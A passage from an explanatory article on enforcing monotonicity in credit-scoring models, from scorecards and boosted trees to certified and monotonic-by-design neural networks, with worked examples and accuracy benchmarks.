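Limiting the sign of each weight is enough, because a weight has the same effect for every applicant. Suppose training without limits would give years in the job a weight of −2, and no other weight has the wrong sign. With the usual loss functions, training under the limit sets that weight to zero and adjusts the others to compensate. An extra year in the job then neither lowers nor raises an applicant's score.

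Many scorecards award points for ranges, such as 0 points for under two years in the job, 4 for two to four years and 8 for longer. Monotonicity here requires that the points never fall from one range to the next.

### Additive models

An additive model is monotonic in a feature if that feature's curve never falls, or never rises if the required relationship is decreasing. The developer can enforce this during training or correct the curve afterwards, usually with isotonic regression. For an increasing relationship, this finds the curve closest to the original that never falls, giving more weight to feature values that are common among borrowers.

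Take the curve that rose by 2 points a year up to year four and then fell by 3 points a year. In whole years from one to six, it gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 5 and 2 points. Suppose the lender's records cover 90 borrowers with four years in the job, 20 with five and 10 with six. Isotonic regression merges neighbouring values that are in the wrong order and replaces them with their weighted average:

(90 × 8 + 20 × 5 + 10 × 2) ÷ 120 = 7

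The corrected curve gives 2, 4, 6, 7, 7 and 7 points. An applicant with an income of 2.8 and debt payments of 1 gets 13 points from those two features, so she reaches 20 after four years and no longer drops below it in later years.

*ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, InterpretML's manual page for a widely used additive model, recommends making curves monotone after training, because during training the software may compensate for a constraint on one feature by using a correlated one. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers behind this type of model, explains in the GitHub discussion *Monotone models* that if the data contain two copies of a feature and the developer constrains only one, training can use the other to undo the constraint.

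For example, a lender might record an applicant's time in her job in both years and months, and constrain only the years. The trained model could then add 2 points for each year and subtract 0.25 for each month, so she would lose a point for every year she stayed. The model is still monotonic in years, because the definition holds months fixed, but nobody can add a year without adding twelve months. The developer should remove such duplicates or constrain them all. Caruana agrees that constraints during training work best when every feature needs one.

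Some additive models also include pairwise terms, which depend on two features. As income rises, a term for income and debt payments could fall faster than the income curve rises, which would lower the total score. InterpretML therefore advises developers to leave out any pairwise term that contains a feature whose overall effect must be monotonic.

### Boosted trees

Gradient boosting builds an ensemble one small tree at a time, with each new tree correcting the errors left by the earlier trees combined. Each tree sorts applicants into groups called leaves, and each leaf has a value that is added to the score of every applicant in that leaf.

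Suppose the score may only rise with income, and housing has no constraint. The software tests a split at an income of 3, which gives applicants below 3 a value of 0.3 and the rest 0.6. The higher-income group has the higher value, so the split is allowed. If the values were reversed, the software would reject the split and try another.

This check isn't enough, because later splits can break the order. Suppose the software then divides both groups by housing, and the best-fitting values for homeowners are 0.9 on low incomes and 0.8 on higher ones. A homeowner whose income rose past 3 would lose 0.1.

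To prevent this, the software passes bounds down the tree. The simplest method sets the bound at the midpoint of the two values, which is 0.45 here. Every later leaf must have a value of at most 0.45 on the low-income side and at least 0.45 on the high-income side, so no low-income leaf can end up above a high-income one. Splits on housing inherit these bounds, and further splits on income tighten them.

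The midpoint rule is stricter than necessary, as Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) show in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*. The table uses the numbers from their example, with income and housing as the features.

| Group | Best-fitting value | Midpoint rule | Looser rule | Loosest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 3, renting | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
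| Income below 3, owning | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Income 3 or more, renting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income 3 or more, owning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The best-fitting values are already monotonic, since the value rises with income for both renters and owners. But the midpoint rule lowers the value for low-income owners from 0.7 to 0.45. The looser rule caps it at 0.5, the lowest value on the high-income side. The loosest rule compares owners only with owners, so the cap is 0.8 and the value can stay at 0.7. This rule takes more computation because the software must track separate bounds for different parts of each leaf.

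Once every tree is monotonic, the ensemble is too. Its score is the sum of the trees' outputs:

F(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_M(x)

If an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, no tree's output falls, so the sum can't fall either. Suppose a second tree subtracts 0.1 for incomes below 2.5 and adds 0.1 for all others. When a renter's income rises from 2.4 to 3.1, the first tree's output goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and the second's from −0.1 to 0.1, so her total rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

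A sum of trees can be monotonic even if some of the trees aren't, so requiring each tree to be monotonic rules out some acceptable models. Later trees can correct much of the error that the constraint causes in earlier ones, which makes this less of a problem.

XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* illustrates the result with simulated data in which the outcome rises with one feature and falls with another, with waves on top of both trends. The unconstrained model reproduces the waves, while the constrained model flattens them and keeps the trends. Flattening the waves is useful if they are noise, but it discards real information if they aren't.

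### How the libraries differ

In XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three popular libraries for boosted trees, the developer assigns each feature +1, −1 or 0. Koklev notes that XGBoost and LightGBM mainly restrict splits and bound leaf values. LightGBM offers the three rules in the table as "basic", "intermediate" and "advanced", and uses "basic" by default.

LightGBM can also discourage constrained splits near the top of a tree, where they restrict the most leaves. Auguste and colleagues proposed this because the software chooses each split for its immediate benefit, without accounting for how much the bounds will limit later splits. With a penalty setting of 2, LightGBM avoids constrained splits in the top two levels, halves their estimated benefit at the third level and reduces it by a quarter at the fourth.

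Monotonicity constraints can make XGBoost's trees unnecessarily shallow. The library's faster training methods consider only a limited number of split points, and the constraints may rule out all of them. Allowing more split points can reduce the problem.

CatBoost normally uses symmetric trees, which apply the same split to every group at a given level. Koklev says that CatBoost preserves monotonicity by shrinking the model at each step, but the trees themselves must also be monotonic. According to CatBoost, shrinkage multiplies the model by a positive number of at most 1, which can make a step in the wrong direction smaller but can't reverse it.

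LightGBM has an option to fit a linear formula in each leaf instead of a single value. This can break the guarantee, because the software doesn't apply the constraints when it fits those formulas. A developer could set the constraint for income to +1 and still get a leaf in which the score falls as income rises.

### Who chooses the directions?

The software enforces a wrong direction as strictly as a right one, so the modeller has to choose each direction carefully. Koklev based his choices on economic reasoning and earlier research, then checked them against the training data. He also checked that the numbers in each column ran in the order he assumed. If a lender coded job length as 1 for over seven years and 5 for unemployed, a constraint that made the score rise with the code would favour unemployed applicants.

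The Alan Turing Institute's *Monotonicity Constraints* warns that these choices require considerable expertise in the subject. In the GitHub discussion, a user who works in insurance says managers sometimes ask for particular features to have an effect in only one direction. Another user points out that without constraints, a lender might have to tell an applicant that her debt was both too high and too low.

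Experts can disagree about whether a feature should raise or lower a prediction. Auguste and colleagues tested their methods on US census data and required the predicted chance of earning over $50,000 to rise with age, education and weekly hours. The requirement for age is doubtful because many people earn less as they approach retirement.

InterpretML's correction tool can automatically choose a direction from the trend in a feature's curve. This is convenient but relies on the trend being right. In Lipton's pneumonia example, an automatic choice would have enforced the misleading link between asthma and a lower risk of death.

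Categorical features usually have no natural order, and LightGBM and CatBoost allow monotonicity constraints only on numerical features. But if the categories have a clear order, they can be coded as numbers. Auguste and colleagues replaced the names of education levels with an equivalent numerical scale, which they could then constrain. A lender could similarly code having a guarantor as 1 and having none as 0.

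### When one feature should count more than another

Monotonicity constraints on single features don't control how the effects of different features compare. Suppose a scorecard takes off 2 points for each late payment in the past two years and 3 for each older one. Both weights have the right sign. But when a late payment becomes two years old, it moves from one count to the other, and the borrower loses another point just because time has passed.

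The pairwise monotonicity of Chen and Ye rules this out. For a score where higher is better, with r recent late payments and o older ones, it requires

f(r + c, o) ≤ f(r, o + c)

for every c > 0, in the weak version only when r = o and in the strong version for all values. In a scorecard with fixed weights, both versions just mean that a recent late payment must cost at least as many points as an older one. In an additive model, the weak version holds if, at every value, the curve for recent late payments falls at least as steeply as the curve for older ones.

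In *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, Chen and Zhang (2023) argue that developers should enforce such rules even when the data suggest the opposite, because people should have a chance to move on from old mistakes. They add that a model that penalised misdemeanours more than felonies could encourage people to commit the more serious crime. Probably few offenders would plan around a risk score, but borrowers might well respond to a similar flaw in a credit model.

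Chen and Ye give an example with payments over 60 days late and payments 30 to 59 days late. No borrower in the records has one of each, so a model can fit the records perfectly and still be wrong about that case. The first four columns of the table come from their example, and the last shows what happens if the developer changes the features. The figures are probabilities of default, so lower is better.

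| Over 60 days late | 30 to 59 days late | True risk | Additive model | Additive model with changed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In the additive model, predicted risk rises with both features, and even the weak pairwise condition holds. But a borrower with one late payment of each kind has a predicted risk of 0.50. If she leaves the newer debt unpaid for another month, she will have two payments over 60 days late, and her predicted risk will fall to 0.40.

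Chen and Ye prove that additive models often can't satisfy the strong condition. It requires the curve for the more serious feature to be at least as steep at every point as the curve for the less serious feature is at any point. If the more serious feature's curve levels off anywhere, the other curve must be flat everywhere. Curves often level off, since a tenth late payment is usually less informative than the first. Chen and Ye instead model the two features together in a single term, which is harder to read than two curves.

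A developer can sometimes avoid this by replacing the separate counts of the two kinds with the total number of late payments and the number over 60 days late. Risk rises with both features. When a payment passes 60 days, the total stays the same and the number over 60 days late goes up, so the predicted risk can't fall. In the example, the total adds 0.20 for one late payment and 0.30 for two, and having any over 60 days late adds another 0.10. The borrower with one of each now has a risk of 0.40 and gains nothing by letting the other payment pass 60 days. The same change works for boosted trees, whose settings constrain only one feature at a time.

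### What remains unreadable

A constrained ensemble is still a black box. If the invented lender used one, an applicant would know that a raise couldn't hurt her but not how large a raise she needed. That amount could depend on every other feature in the model, including her debt payments and housing. Because trees use cut-off points, a raise of 200 might have no effect while one of 210 got her approved. For unconstrained features, she wouldn't know whether an increase would help or hurt her.

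Plots help only a little in checking monotonicity. XGBoost's documentation plots the effect of one feature with the others held at their average values, but the curve may be different for an applicant who is far from average.

Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023), in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*, turn a constrained ensemble into a model that people can read. They first select the most important pairs of features, then train XGBoost with monotonicity constraints and allow only those pairs to interact. Each leaf then depends on one or two features, so they can add up the leaf values into a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair. Finally, they move any part of a surface that depends on only one feature into that feature's curve, which rearranges the sum without changing the predictions.

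The complete model is monotonic, but its individual curves may not be. An applicant who saw a dip in the income curve might conclude that a raise would hurt her, even though the surfaces that include income more than offset the dip. To find the effect of a raise, she would have to read the income curve together with every surface that includes income, and a model with ten features could have up to nine of these. Hu and colleagues leave open whether each curve should be monotonic too.

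## Can a neural network be guaranteed to be monotonic?

A developer can guarantee that a neural network is monotonic, but only by checking the finished network, correcting its scores or restricting its design in advance. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve called an activation. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero:

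ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer produces the score. A feature such as income can affect the score along thousands of paths, some raising it and others lowering it, so looking at individual weights isn't enough to determine the direction of its overall effect.

Ordinary training often produces a network that violates monotonicity somewhere. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) fitted networks to noisy data with gaps. The unconstrained ones followed the noise up and down and behaved unpredictably where data were missing. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues looked for violations in the best unconstrained networks they could train on four public data sets. In the data on fuel consumption, up to half of the cars had a counterpart that broke monotonicity,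 and across all the data sets the share reached 98%.

### Penalties for slopes in the wrong direction

The easiest remedy is to add a penalty to the loss that training minimises. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, use

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of max(0, −slope)²

The slope is the rate at which the score rises with a constrained feature at a given point. A slope of −2 adds 4 to the penalty, while a positive slope adds nothing. With several constrained features, the total penalty is the sum of their individual penalties. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy.

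*CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), which uses similar penalties to price catastrophe bonds, argues that a penalty of zero guarantees no violations because the average covers every region of possible inputs. That is true of the exact average, but Liu and colleagues could only estimate theirs, from 1,024 random points at each training step. They expected thousands of steps to cover the inputs well.

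Penalising slopes at random points during training can miss violations when there are many features. If the score falls with income only when each of ten features is in a particular tenth of its range, the violation affects one ten-billionth of all possible inputs. Training for 10,000 steps would test about 10 million random points and would almost certainly miss it. Penalising slopes at the profiles of past borrowers instead would leave gaps wherever the lender has few records. For this reason, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, call penalties "soft" monotonicity and use "hard" monotonicity for networks that are monotonic by design.

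Plots can miss the remaining violations too. Liu and colleagues trained a network on the COMPAS data with a penalty meant to make the predicted risk of reoffending rise with four counts of past offences. For one defendant, they plotted the prediction against each count separately, and the plots showed no violations. But when they lowered several counts together, the predicted risk went up. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) tested networks on simulated financial histories and also found violations in those trained with a penalty, but none in those that were monotonic by design.

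### Searching a trained network for violations

Suppose the invented lender's network awards points for monthly income, in thousands, as follows:

income points = 10 × ReLU(income) − 14 × ReLU(income − 3) + 8 × ReLU(income − 3.5)

An income of 3 earns 30 points, and an income of 3.5 earns 35 − 7 = 28. Two applicants who differ only in these incomes are a violating pair, because the one with the higher income gets the lower score.

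Sivaraman and colleagues find such pairs with a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. For each ReLU unit, the conditions require the output to equal the unit's total if that total is positive, and to be zero otherwise. They then add the conditions for a violating pair. The solver either finds a pair or proves that none exists. It can search one feature at a time, as long as it considers every possible value of the others. The COMPAS plots did not show the violation because they kept the other counts at one defendant's current values.

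Liu and colleagues search for the smallest slope instead. A ReLU unit is either on, when its total is positive, or off. With z = 1 for on and z = 0 for off, the slope in the income example is

slope = 10z₁ − 14z₂ + 8z₃

| Income | Units that are on | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | First | 10 |
| 3 to 3.5 | First and second | 10 − 14 = −4 |
| Above 3.5 | All three | 10 − 14 + 8 = 4 |

The smallest slope is −4, so the network is not monotonic. The search has to exclude combinations of units that no input can produce, such as the second unit being on alone, which would give a slope of −14. Liu and colleagues therefore set up the search as a mixed-integer program, in which the on-off variables must be 0 or 1 but the features can take any value within set ranges. If the smallest slope is zero or more, the network is monotonic for every input within those ranges.

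If a network fails, the developer trains it further with λ ten times as large, and repeats this until it passes. If retraining changed the −14 in the example to −9, the three slopes would be 10, 1 and 9, and the network would pass despite its negative weight. In one certified network, 42,972 of 100,000 paths from constrained features to the output had a negative effect on their own, so a check of only the weights' signs would have rejected it.

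Any network that passes certification is provably monotonic over the ranges checked, but training is not guaranteed to ever produce a network that passes. Sartor and colleagues list certification among the methods that do not guarantee monotonicity, which understates what passing proves.

### Why checking gets hard

Liu and colleagues certified two-layer networks with 100 units in the first layer in under four seconds, on a computer with 48 processor cores. They consider exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 on-off variables, but a solver can stop early and report a lower bound on the smallest slope. A bound of 0.2 proves that the network is monotonic, while a bound of −14 doesn't settle the question, because the true minimum could still be positive.

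For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues split the layers into consecutive pairs and check each pair separately. If every pair preserves order, so does the whole network. But a network can be monotonic even if some of its pairs aren't, so this test would reject some acceptable networks. To avoid that, they apply the penalty to every pair during training.

Better software is unlikely to remove the difficulty, because checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, even for a single feature. Wurm (2026) proves this in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* and credits the result to an earlier paper, *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025), which proved it for a broader class of monotonicity rules that can also compare combinations of features.

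A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof. Here the proof is a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity, which anyone can confirm by running the network twice. A "yes" answer may have no short proof, since it must hold for every possible input. A co-NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. Unless P equals NP, no method can check every network quickly.

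The newer proof builds a network around a logic puzzle. Part of the network computes a value g, which is zero for all inputs if the puzzle has no solution and reaches 1 at any solution that exists. The final score is ReLU(g − t), where t is a feature between 0 and 1 that should never lower the score. If the puzzle has no solution, the score is always zero, so the network is monotonic. If there is a solution, raising t from 0 to 1 at that solution lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the network is not monotonic. A fast, general test for monotonicity would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

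This is a worst-case result. A network with 100 ReLU units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off combinations, about 10³⁰, yet solvers can often check one because they rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. But with thousands or millions of units, a lender may be unable to prove that a monotonic network is monotonic. Networks with smooth activations, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, can be even harder to check. Wurm thinks this explains why existing checkers either handle only networks made of straight-line pieces or sometimes fail to reach an answer. He considers it reasonable to design networks that don't need the check.

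He also states that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring. Tan more cautiously describes monotonicity as a standard way for lenders to meet supervisors' expectations that models be sound and explainable. Tan considers the strict requirement that every input affect the score in the right direction a choice rather than a legal mandate.

### Using the violations

Sivaraman and colleagues use violations to improve the network. For each past case, the solver finds the worst violating counterpart on either side, if there is one. They add these counterparts to the training data, train again, and repeat. The counterparts are invented and have no real outcomes, so in yes-or-no tasks each gets the same outcome as the original case. In tasks that predict a number, the original and its counterparts all get the average of the network's predictions for them. Retraining this way reduced the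 number of violations in test data by 62% on average, but some usually remained.

One method guarantees monotonic scores by correcting each prediction as it is made. A solver searches the applicant's own profile and all others that are no better in the constrained features and identical in the rest, and the lender uses the highest score among them. In the income example, an applicant earning 3.5 would get 30 points instead of 28, because someone earning 3 gets 30. If she improves her profile, the new search includes every profile in the old one, so her score can't fall. The search has to vary all the constrained features together, because combining a separate search for each feature doesn't guarantee a monotonic result.

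These corrected scores form the "upper envelope". The lower envelope instead gives each applicant the lowest score among profiles at least as good as hers, so someone earning 3 would get 28. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever envelope fits the training data better. That choice would matter to applicants near the threshold, because some can qualify under the upper envelope but not under the lower one.

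Correcting one prediction took a few seconds on the car data, while searching all possible inputs for the pair of profiles that most violates monotonicity took 48 minutes for a single feature. The correction is faster because one of the two profiles is already known. But the lender has to run the solver for every applicant and every change she asks about, and larger networks take longer.

### Building monotonicity into the network

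The simplest design uses only non-negative weights and increasing activation functions. Raising any feature then cannot lower the output of any unit, so it cannot lower the final score. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises how to limit the guarantee to chosen features. In the first layer, weights must be non-negative for features that should raise the score and non-positive for those that should lower it, while weights for the remaining features can have either sign. All weights in later layers must be non-negative.

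With ReLU units, this design rules out too many functions. ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as its input rises. Adding convex curves with non-negative weights gives another convex curve, and so does passing the result through another ReLU. So however large the network is, each extra year in the job must add at least as many points as the year before.

The corrected curve for the invented lender breaks this rule. It gives 2, 4, 6, 7, 7 and 7 points for one to six years in the job. A convex curve's value at four years can't exceed the average of its values at two and six years, which here is (4 + 7) ÷ 2 = 5.5, but the lender's curve gives 7. A convex network would therefore have to be wrong by at least 0.75 points at one of those three years. Many credit features have diminishing effects like this, so the restriction matters in practice.

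Developers long avoided the problem by using activations such as the sigmoid, which level off at both ends. Networks with these activations can represent any monotonic shape, but they are hard to train. When all weights are non-negative, each unit's total tends to become large, which puts the unit on the flat part of the curve, where small changes to the weights have almost no effect. The score also can't rise beyond a fixed maximum.

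Sartor and colleagues found that activations need to level off on only one side, as long as the side alternates between layers. ReLU levels off on the left, for negative totals. Its mirror image levels off on the right:

ReLU′(z) = −ReLU(−z) = min(0, z)

A single mirrored unit reproduces the job curve exactly at all six values:

points = 7 + ReLU′(2 × years − 7)

After three years this gives 7 − 1 = 6, and from four years on it gives 7. Mirrored units alone would allow only curves that never get steeper. Using both kinds removes the limit, because together they can form a step:

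step(x) ≈ ReLU(ReLU′(αx) + 1)

For x of zero or more, this equals 1. Below zero it drops to 0, and the larger α is, the more sudden the drop. A network can combine steps in several features into a staircase that follows any monotonic function as closely as the developer wants. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are enough, however many features there are. Earlier work had proved the four-layer result only for step activations, which are difficult to train.

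A four-layer ReLU network whose weights are all zero or less also works. Two layers of negative weights restore the original order by reversing it twice, and they turn every other layer's ReLU into its mirror image. For practical use, Sartor and colleagues allow weights of both signs. Positive weights multiply σ(x), where σ is the activation, and negative weights multiply σ(−x), which falls as x rises, so both contributions increase with x. In a test on the monotonic function cos(x) + x, this version learned much faster than a sigmoid network, while a ReLU network with non-negative weights couldn't fit the function.

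The theorem shows that suitable weights exist. It doesn't say how many units a network needs or whether training will find the weights.

Lattice networks are built from lattices, which store a score for each corner of a grid and blend the nearest stored scores for profiles in between. With two features, one of them income, and two grid values each, a lattice stores four scores. To make it monotonic in income, the developer requires each high-income score to be at least as high as the low-income score beside it. Twenty such features would need more than a million corners, so developers combine many small lattices that use a few features each. Sivaraman and colleagues consider lattices too rigid, and Liu and colleagues note that deep lattice networks need many parameters to perform well.

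*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) introduced another design, Max-Monotone Networks, which have several branches. Each branch calculates several weighted sums of the features with non-negative weights, takes the largest, and passes it through a small monotonic network. The final output is the smallest branch output. Taking a minimum can make a curve flatten, so the full network doesn't have to be convex. With features scaled from 0 to 1, this design can approximate any continuous monotonic function whose slopes are bounded. Alavi and colleagues built it to prove the safety of systems such as traffic and power networks, and did not test it on credit data.

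### How accurate are monotonic networks?

Sivaraman and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with unconstrained networks. The first two rows of the table show mean squared error, where lower is better, and the last two show the share of correct predictions.

| Data and constrained features | Unconstrained | With envelope | Retrained on violations | Retrained, with envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
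| Auto MPG: weight, engine size, horsepower | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.63 | 8.81 |
| Boston Housing: crime rate | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.66 | 11.07 |
| Heart Disease: blood pressure, cholesterol | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Adult: weekly working hours | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Only the models in the two envelope columns are guaranteed to be monotonic. On these data sets, the guarantee barely reduced accuracy, and retraining reduced the error on house prices by nearly a fifth. The differences on the car and heart data are small compared with the variation between test runs, which was about ±3 for the unconstrained car network. None of the four tasks is a lending decision. Liu and colleagues also found almost no difference in accuracy on pictures of handwritten digits, but there they constrained two units inside the network instead of its input features.

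For lending and reoffending, Liu and colleagues and Sartor and colleagues compare monotonic models only with other monotonic models. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions that Sartor and colleagues report. The Loan Defaulter data contain about half a million loans.

| Monotonic model | Loan Defaulter | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating network (Sartor and colleagues) | 65.4 | 69.5 |
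| Certified network (Liu and colleagues) | 65.2 | 68.8 |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid units | 65.2 | 69.3 |
| Deep lattice network | 65.1 | 67.9 |
| XGBoost with constraints | 63.7 | 68.5 |

The networks are within 0.3 percentage points of one another on the loan data. The ranking on COMPAS is fragile, because Liu and colleagues report only 67.3% for their own network with non-negative weights, two points below the figure in the table. How researchers set up a competing method can therefore affect the results more than the choice between methods. Neither set of tests includes an unconstrained network, so these figures can't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring monotonicity in lending.

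Tan argues that many lenders should compare a monotonic network with constrained boosted trees rather than with an unconstrained network. A lender that summarises each borrower's history in monotonic features, such as average or highest balance, and feeds them to constrained trees already has a monotonic model, so the question is whether a network that learns its own summaries predicts better. In Tan's simulations, the network generally matched the strongest hand-built alternatives. Its AUC was up to 0.019 higher than with a fixed set of summaries that discounted old behaviour at the wrong rate. It also kept ranking borrowers whose values were beyond the range of the training data, while the trees gave many of them the same score.

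### What the guarantee covers

| Method | Guaranteed monotonic? | For which inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty or retraining on violations | No | None |
| Certification | Yes, if the network passes | All inputs within the ranges checked |
| Envelope | Yes, for the corrected scores | All inputs within the ranges searched |
| Monotonic design | Yes | All inputs |

Each guarantee covers only the features that the developer chose to constrain. In the Loan Defaulter tests, these were 5 of the 28 features: bankruptcies, debt relative to income, credit score, length of employment and annual income.

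A certificate also applies only to the network that passed the check. If the lender retrains the network on new records, it must run the check again, whereas a monotonic design keeps its guarantee whatever weights training produces. A lender may also estimate uncertainty by running a network many times with random units switched off. A certificate for the full network doesn't cover these reduced networks, but they are all monotonic if the full network has non-negative weights and increasing activations.

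The single-query test for recourse works only if the lender knows that the model is monotonic, and training with a penalty doesn't guarantee that. If the network is certified, the applicant's best reachable profile must also lie within the ranges that were checked. If the lender uses an envelope, it must run the query on the corrected score, because the network's own score might be lower for her best profile than for a worse one.

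## What do monotonicity constraints cost in accuracy?

Monotonicity constraints usually reduce accuracy only slightly in credit scoring. Koklev found that they lowered the AUC of boosted trees by an average of 0.3% or less on three of five public data sets, and by 2.4% on the data set with the largest drop. A constraint can improve a model if it removes a pattern that was noise, but removing a real pattern makes the predictions worse, and more data won't correct them.

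### Noise and real patterns

The invented lender's curve for years in the job fell after year four because a few long-serving borrowers had defaulted. The lender had records of only ten borrowers with six years in the job. Even if their true default rate was 10%, there was a 7% chance that three or more of the ten would default, which would make the group look at least three times as risky as it is. A data set with twenty separate groups like this one would have about a 77% chance of containing at least one such fluke. An unconstrained model may learn the fluke as a real pattern. A constrained model can't learn a fluke that contradicts its constraint, so it may predict better for new applicants.

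With 10,000 borrowers in each group, flukes of this size almost never happen. If the curve still fell after year four, borrowers who had been in their jobs longer would probably really be riskier, perhaps because many of them worked in a declining industry. A constrained model would have to rate them at least as safe as otherwise identical newer employees, so its predictions for them would be wrong however many records it was trained on.

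Constraints can therefore help most when data are scarce. Chen and Ye tried them on records of 299 heart failure patients. Their unconstrained additive network predicted that high blood pressure and diabetes improved a patient's chances of survival. Constraints on single features and on pairs of features removed this mistake, raised the AUC from 0.898 to 0.906 and lowered the error rate from 18.9% to 17.6%. Those error rates match 14 and 13 mistakes among 74 patients, so the drop in error may reflect a single patient. On the larger Give Me Some Credit and COMPAS data, the same constraints changed the AUC by 0.004 or less.

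### Koklev's benchmark

For each data set, Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without in each of XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, using the same records and features. He searched the same range of settings for both, usually 625 combinations, and kept the best for each. On Give Me Some Credit, the best unconstrained XGBoost model had 2,000 trees of up to three levels, while the best constrained one had 500 trees of up to nine. A lender that switched on constraints without adjusting the other settings might therefore lose more accuracy than he measured.

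Koklev calculated how much performance models lose under monotonicity constraints, measured by AUC and by the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for default and 0 for repayment, so a lower score is better. If a model gives a borrower a 20% chance of default, she contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the average if she repays and 0.8² = 0.64 if she defaults.

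The table gives the prices, meaning the percentage by which each measure worsened, so a negative number means that the constraints helped.

| Data | Training cases | Constrained features | AUC, XGBoost | AUC, LightGBM | AUC, CatBoost | Brier, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
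| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

The constraints reduced AUC by an average of 0.1% on Lending Club and 0.2% on Give Me Some Credit, the two largest data sets. Koklev suggests that abundant data reduce this loss. A simpler explanation may be that an unconstrained model trained on hundreds of thousands of loans has already learned the right direction for features such as income, so the constraints change little.

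To measure uncertainty, Koklev resampled each test set 1,000 times and recalculated how much the constraints changed performance. The 95% interval excluded zero for 10 of the 15 AUC comparisons. The German test set has only 300 borrowers, and its interval for XGBoost runs from a gain of 1.0% to a loss of 3.2%, so the apparent benefit for CatBoost on the same data may be chance. Koklev split each data set only once, so these intervals don't show how much the effect would vary with different training records.

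Percentage falls in AUC can look smaller than they are, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. A fall from 0.800 to 0.781 is only 2.4%, but the model loses more than 6% of its advantage over guessing.

The loss is more serious on the Polish data, where the task is to predict which companies will go bankrupt. The average AUC fell by 2.4% and the Brier score worsened by 12.9%. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, and AUC is not very sensitive to mistakes about such a small group. Koklev also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the companies a model flags actually fail. It dropped by 13.6% to 16.4%, depending on the library, which a bank relying on the constrained model to pick out failing companies would notice.

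Koklev thinks the loss of accuracy may depend on how many features the developer constrains relative to the number of records, but his own data give little support for this. The Polish and German models both have about one constrained feature for every 175 to 180 training cases, yet the average loss of AUC was 2.4% for the Polish model and 0.3% for the German one, although the German figure is very uncertain.

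Overlap between the Polish features is another possible cause. Koklev required predicted risk to fall as net profit rose and as earnings before interest and tax rose, both measured relative to total assets. If net profit stays the same while earnings before interest and tax rise, the company must be paying more interest or tax. Higher interest payments can be a sign of trouble, but the second constraint prevents the model from raising predicted risk in response. With 41 constraints on closely related ratios, there may be many such conflicts.

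### A low price for partial monotonicity

On the Lending Club data, the constraints barely reduced accuracy, but they covered only three of the eight features: annual income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio. Koklev left the other five unconstrained, including loan size. A refused applicant could safely follow advice to raise her income, but asking for a smaller loan might lower her chances.

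None of the five data sets has constraints on every feature, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much accuracy a fully monotonic model would lose. Constraining some features may not make sense. Koklev recommends leaving age unconstrained, for example, because its effect on risk is often U-shaped.

### Whose predicted risk changes?

Predictions for individuals can change substantially even when average accuracy changes little. Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, trained XGBoost on Lending Club loans with and without constraints and compared the predictions for each borrower. The constraints moved predictions towards the average, lowering high risk estimates and raising low ones.

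Isotonic regression had a similar effect on the invented lender's job curve. Borrowers with four, five and six years in the job had received 8, 5 and 2 points, and isotonic regression gave all three groups 7. Those with four years lost a point, and those with six years gained five.

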